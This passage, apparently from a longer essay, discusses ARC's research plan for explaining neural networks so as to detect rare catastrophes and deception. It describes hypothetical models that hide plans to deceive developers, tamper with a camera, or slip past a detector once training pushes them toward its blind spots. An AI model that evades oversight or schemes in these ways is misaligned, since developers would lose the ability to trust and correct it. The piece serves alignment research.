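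He doubted that everything has a short explanation, even in mathematics. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Nearly all mathematicians expect it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to saying that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true.

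Real networks also learn facts that nothing inside the network explains. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what people write. The full reason involves American history, and ARC does not want an explanation of the network to include it. But if developers may accept this regularity without explaining it, they need a reason to require an explanation for "the model behaves well when asked", which might be true only because the model is waiting for a chance to behave badly.

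When Matolcsi was there, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line between the two kinds of fact. An automatic search would have a fixed computing budget and a measure of how useful each part of an explanation was, and would explain the most important things first. Matolcsi pointed out that a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. A search that prefers deeper explanations might then use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's plan to deceive its developers.

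One commenter replied that training already solves a similar problem, since nobody has to specify which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from others. If a measure of explanations followed gradient descent closely enough, it should divide facts the same way, and there would be no reason for it to treat deception as a basic fact. A sceptic answered that gradient descent only has to produce a model that performs well, whereas ARC has to be sure of explaining scheming even when this does not improve the model's performance.

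ARC considered directing the search with a catastrophe detector. A weaker but trusted model might recognise a stronger model's dangerous actions if it had a very long time to think about each one. Developers could then treat the two models as a single system, explain why the detector rarely fires, and trace the explanation back to the parts of the stronger model that matter. Matolcsi said ARC had no actual plan for tracing it back.

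He also worried about explanations that rely on other agents' competence and goals. People expect to find food in a shop because they trust its staff to do their jobs, and an explanation of an AI's success may need similar steps. But "the vault's AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. He did not know how much of this kind of reasoning an explanation could safely contain.

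### Hilton's reply, and ARC's answer in 2026

Hilton replied that he thought the best case for ARC's research was a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought this would be useful for much the same reason as a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms. He saw mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and estimating rare catastrophes as ways to test and refine the framework.

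He took several of Matolcsi's objections seriously, especially regularities in data, false alarms in MAD and the danger that a small estimate would be lost in the noise. False alarms would be a problem even for a fairly accurate detector. If one forecast in a million involved tampering and the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Developers could adjust the detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it might then miss some real tampering.

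Matolcsi replied that even Hilton's limited goal required an account of regularities in data. After discussing this with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic application could avoid the question, because any model worth worrying about would have learned from real data. He still thought the question would be easier to answer once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but accepted that it deserved some effort right away.

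In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC reported that the plan had changed. ARC no longer wants a separate explanation of each behaviour, chosen by importance. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for a single explanation, about as long as the list of parameters, of whatever structure the network has learned. An estimator would use this explanation to answer many questions, and would handle unstructured details by using more computation. The search for an explanation would not have to choose between Newton's theory and the model's deception, because the explanation would not be built to answer a question about either.

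The researcher also proposed treating data differently, by having the explanation assume the simplest possible facts about the world and derive the network's behaviour from them. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network. "This model always behaves well" refers to the whole model, so it is about as complicated as the model itself and should never count as a basic fact.

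This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line better than ARC could in 2025, but it is much more demanding because ARC now has to explain everything a network has learned. ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to include, and the researcher said this part had received less attention. The researcher did not claim to have solved the problem of AIs that build other AIs. ARC hopes to give automated researchers good alignment methods, but cannot guarantee that they will succeed.

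### Why ARC wants to watch training

ARC plans to record a network's structure during training because it may not be recoverable from the finished weights. The worry comes from indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

A simpler example from cryptography shows why this matters. Let G be a function that turns 100 random bits into 200 bits that look random. A program takes an input x and misbehaves if G(x) equals a fixed string t. If the program's author chose t at random, there is almost certainly no such x. But the author could instead have picked a secret s and set t = G(s), so that the program misbehaves on input s. Obfuscation could hide the comparison with t. Even if t is visible, nobody can efficiently tell from it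 how it was chosen if G is secure, but somebody who watched the author choose it would know.

ARC wants to be in that position with neural networks. Ordinary training may not hide much of a network's structure, but ARC's method is meant to work in the worst case, so it has to allow for a network whose structure is as well hidden as cryptography permits.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not yet know what the record should contain. Writing for ARC, Winer discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed would reproduce the network, but only by training it again. Winer tentatively suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

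Watching the training also has to start early. Matolcsi noted that a language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text, before developers train it for particular tasks. If a company came to ARC with an existing model and planned only to adjust it, the record of its training would be missing the most important part. Matolcsi thought this might make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to retrain the model from scratch.

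### Training against an estimate

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts makes an AI's thoughts better but also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. ARC's plan is open to this objection because its last step is to train the network until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small.

How much harm this does depends on how common honest networks are. Suppose a detector passes every honest network and 1% of deceptive ones. If half the networks that training might produce are honest, about 99% of those that pass will be honest. If only one in 10,000 is honest, about 99% will be deceptive. Gradient descent could do more harm than this kind of filtering, because it can follow the slope of the detector's score directly towards deceptive networks that pass.

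The MSP, if true, is a partial answer. It would guarantee that for any parameters, some explanation makes the estimator as accurate as sampling, so training could not move the network to parameters where every explanation failed by that standard. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a fixed detector with permanent blind spots, but ARC's explanation would change with the network and record any structure that training added to lower the estimate.

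Sampling is a low standard for rare events, however. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, and the estimator has enough time for 10,000 runs. The variance is about 10⁻⁶, so the MSP allows a mean squared error of

10⁻⁶ / 10⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is a typical error of 10⁻⁵, ten times the true chance of catastrophe. An estimator that always answered 0 would meet the MSP's requirement. Training against such an estimator could stop once catastrophes had become rare, without removing the network's ability or intention to cause them. ARC needs much more accurate estimators than the MSP requires. Its results on rare events in random networks suggest that this accuracy is sometimes possible, but they don't cover networks under pressure to make the estimate wrong.

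The MSP is also only a claim that an explanation exists. Developers would use whatever explanation their search had found, and training would favour networks whose dangerous structure the search had missed. For the plan to work, the search has to keep up with the network at every step of training, much as the reporter did in Christiano's reply to Soares. ARC acknowledges that its estimator must withstand this pressure, but has not shown how to build one that does. Yudkowsky's argument means that accuracy on ordinary trained networks would not be enough, though it does not prove that ARC will fail.

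### Christiano's odds

Christiano thought it very likely that all computational phenomena have explanations, but gave less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is practical. He saw some reason for optimism in the history of mathematics, where people have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand. He hoped the same would be true of facts that gradient descent discovers.

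He estimated a chance of about 10% that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, extending them to models trained on real data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. Matolcsi had put the chance that the ambitious agenda would work at about zero, but reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

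A 10% chance of success can justify the work if success is valuable enough. Christiano estimated that ARC's next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considered this exceptional for one small organisation. His estimate depends on his confidence that good explanations would transform alignment, a view he said should not be obvious to others.

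He also gave a significant probability that, if ARC's approach was going to fail, ARC would find out within 6–12 months (between February and August 2027). About four months later, in December 2026, Hilton and colleagues published a counterexample that ended one line of research but refuted neither of his predictions. Small trained networks would be a better test. Winer said that continued failure to understand simple examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag". In 2025 Matolcsi said that a single method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would give him hope.
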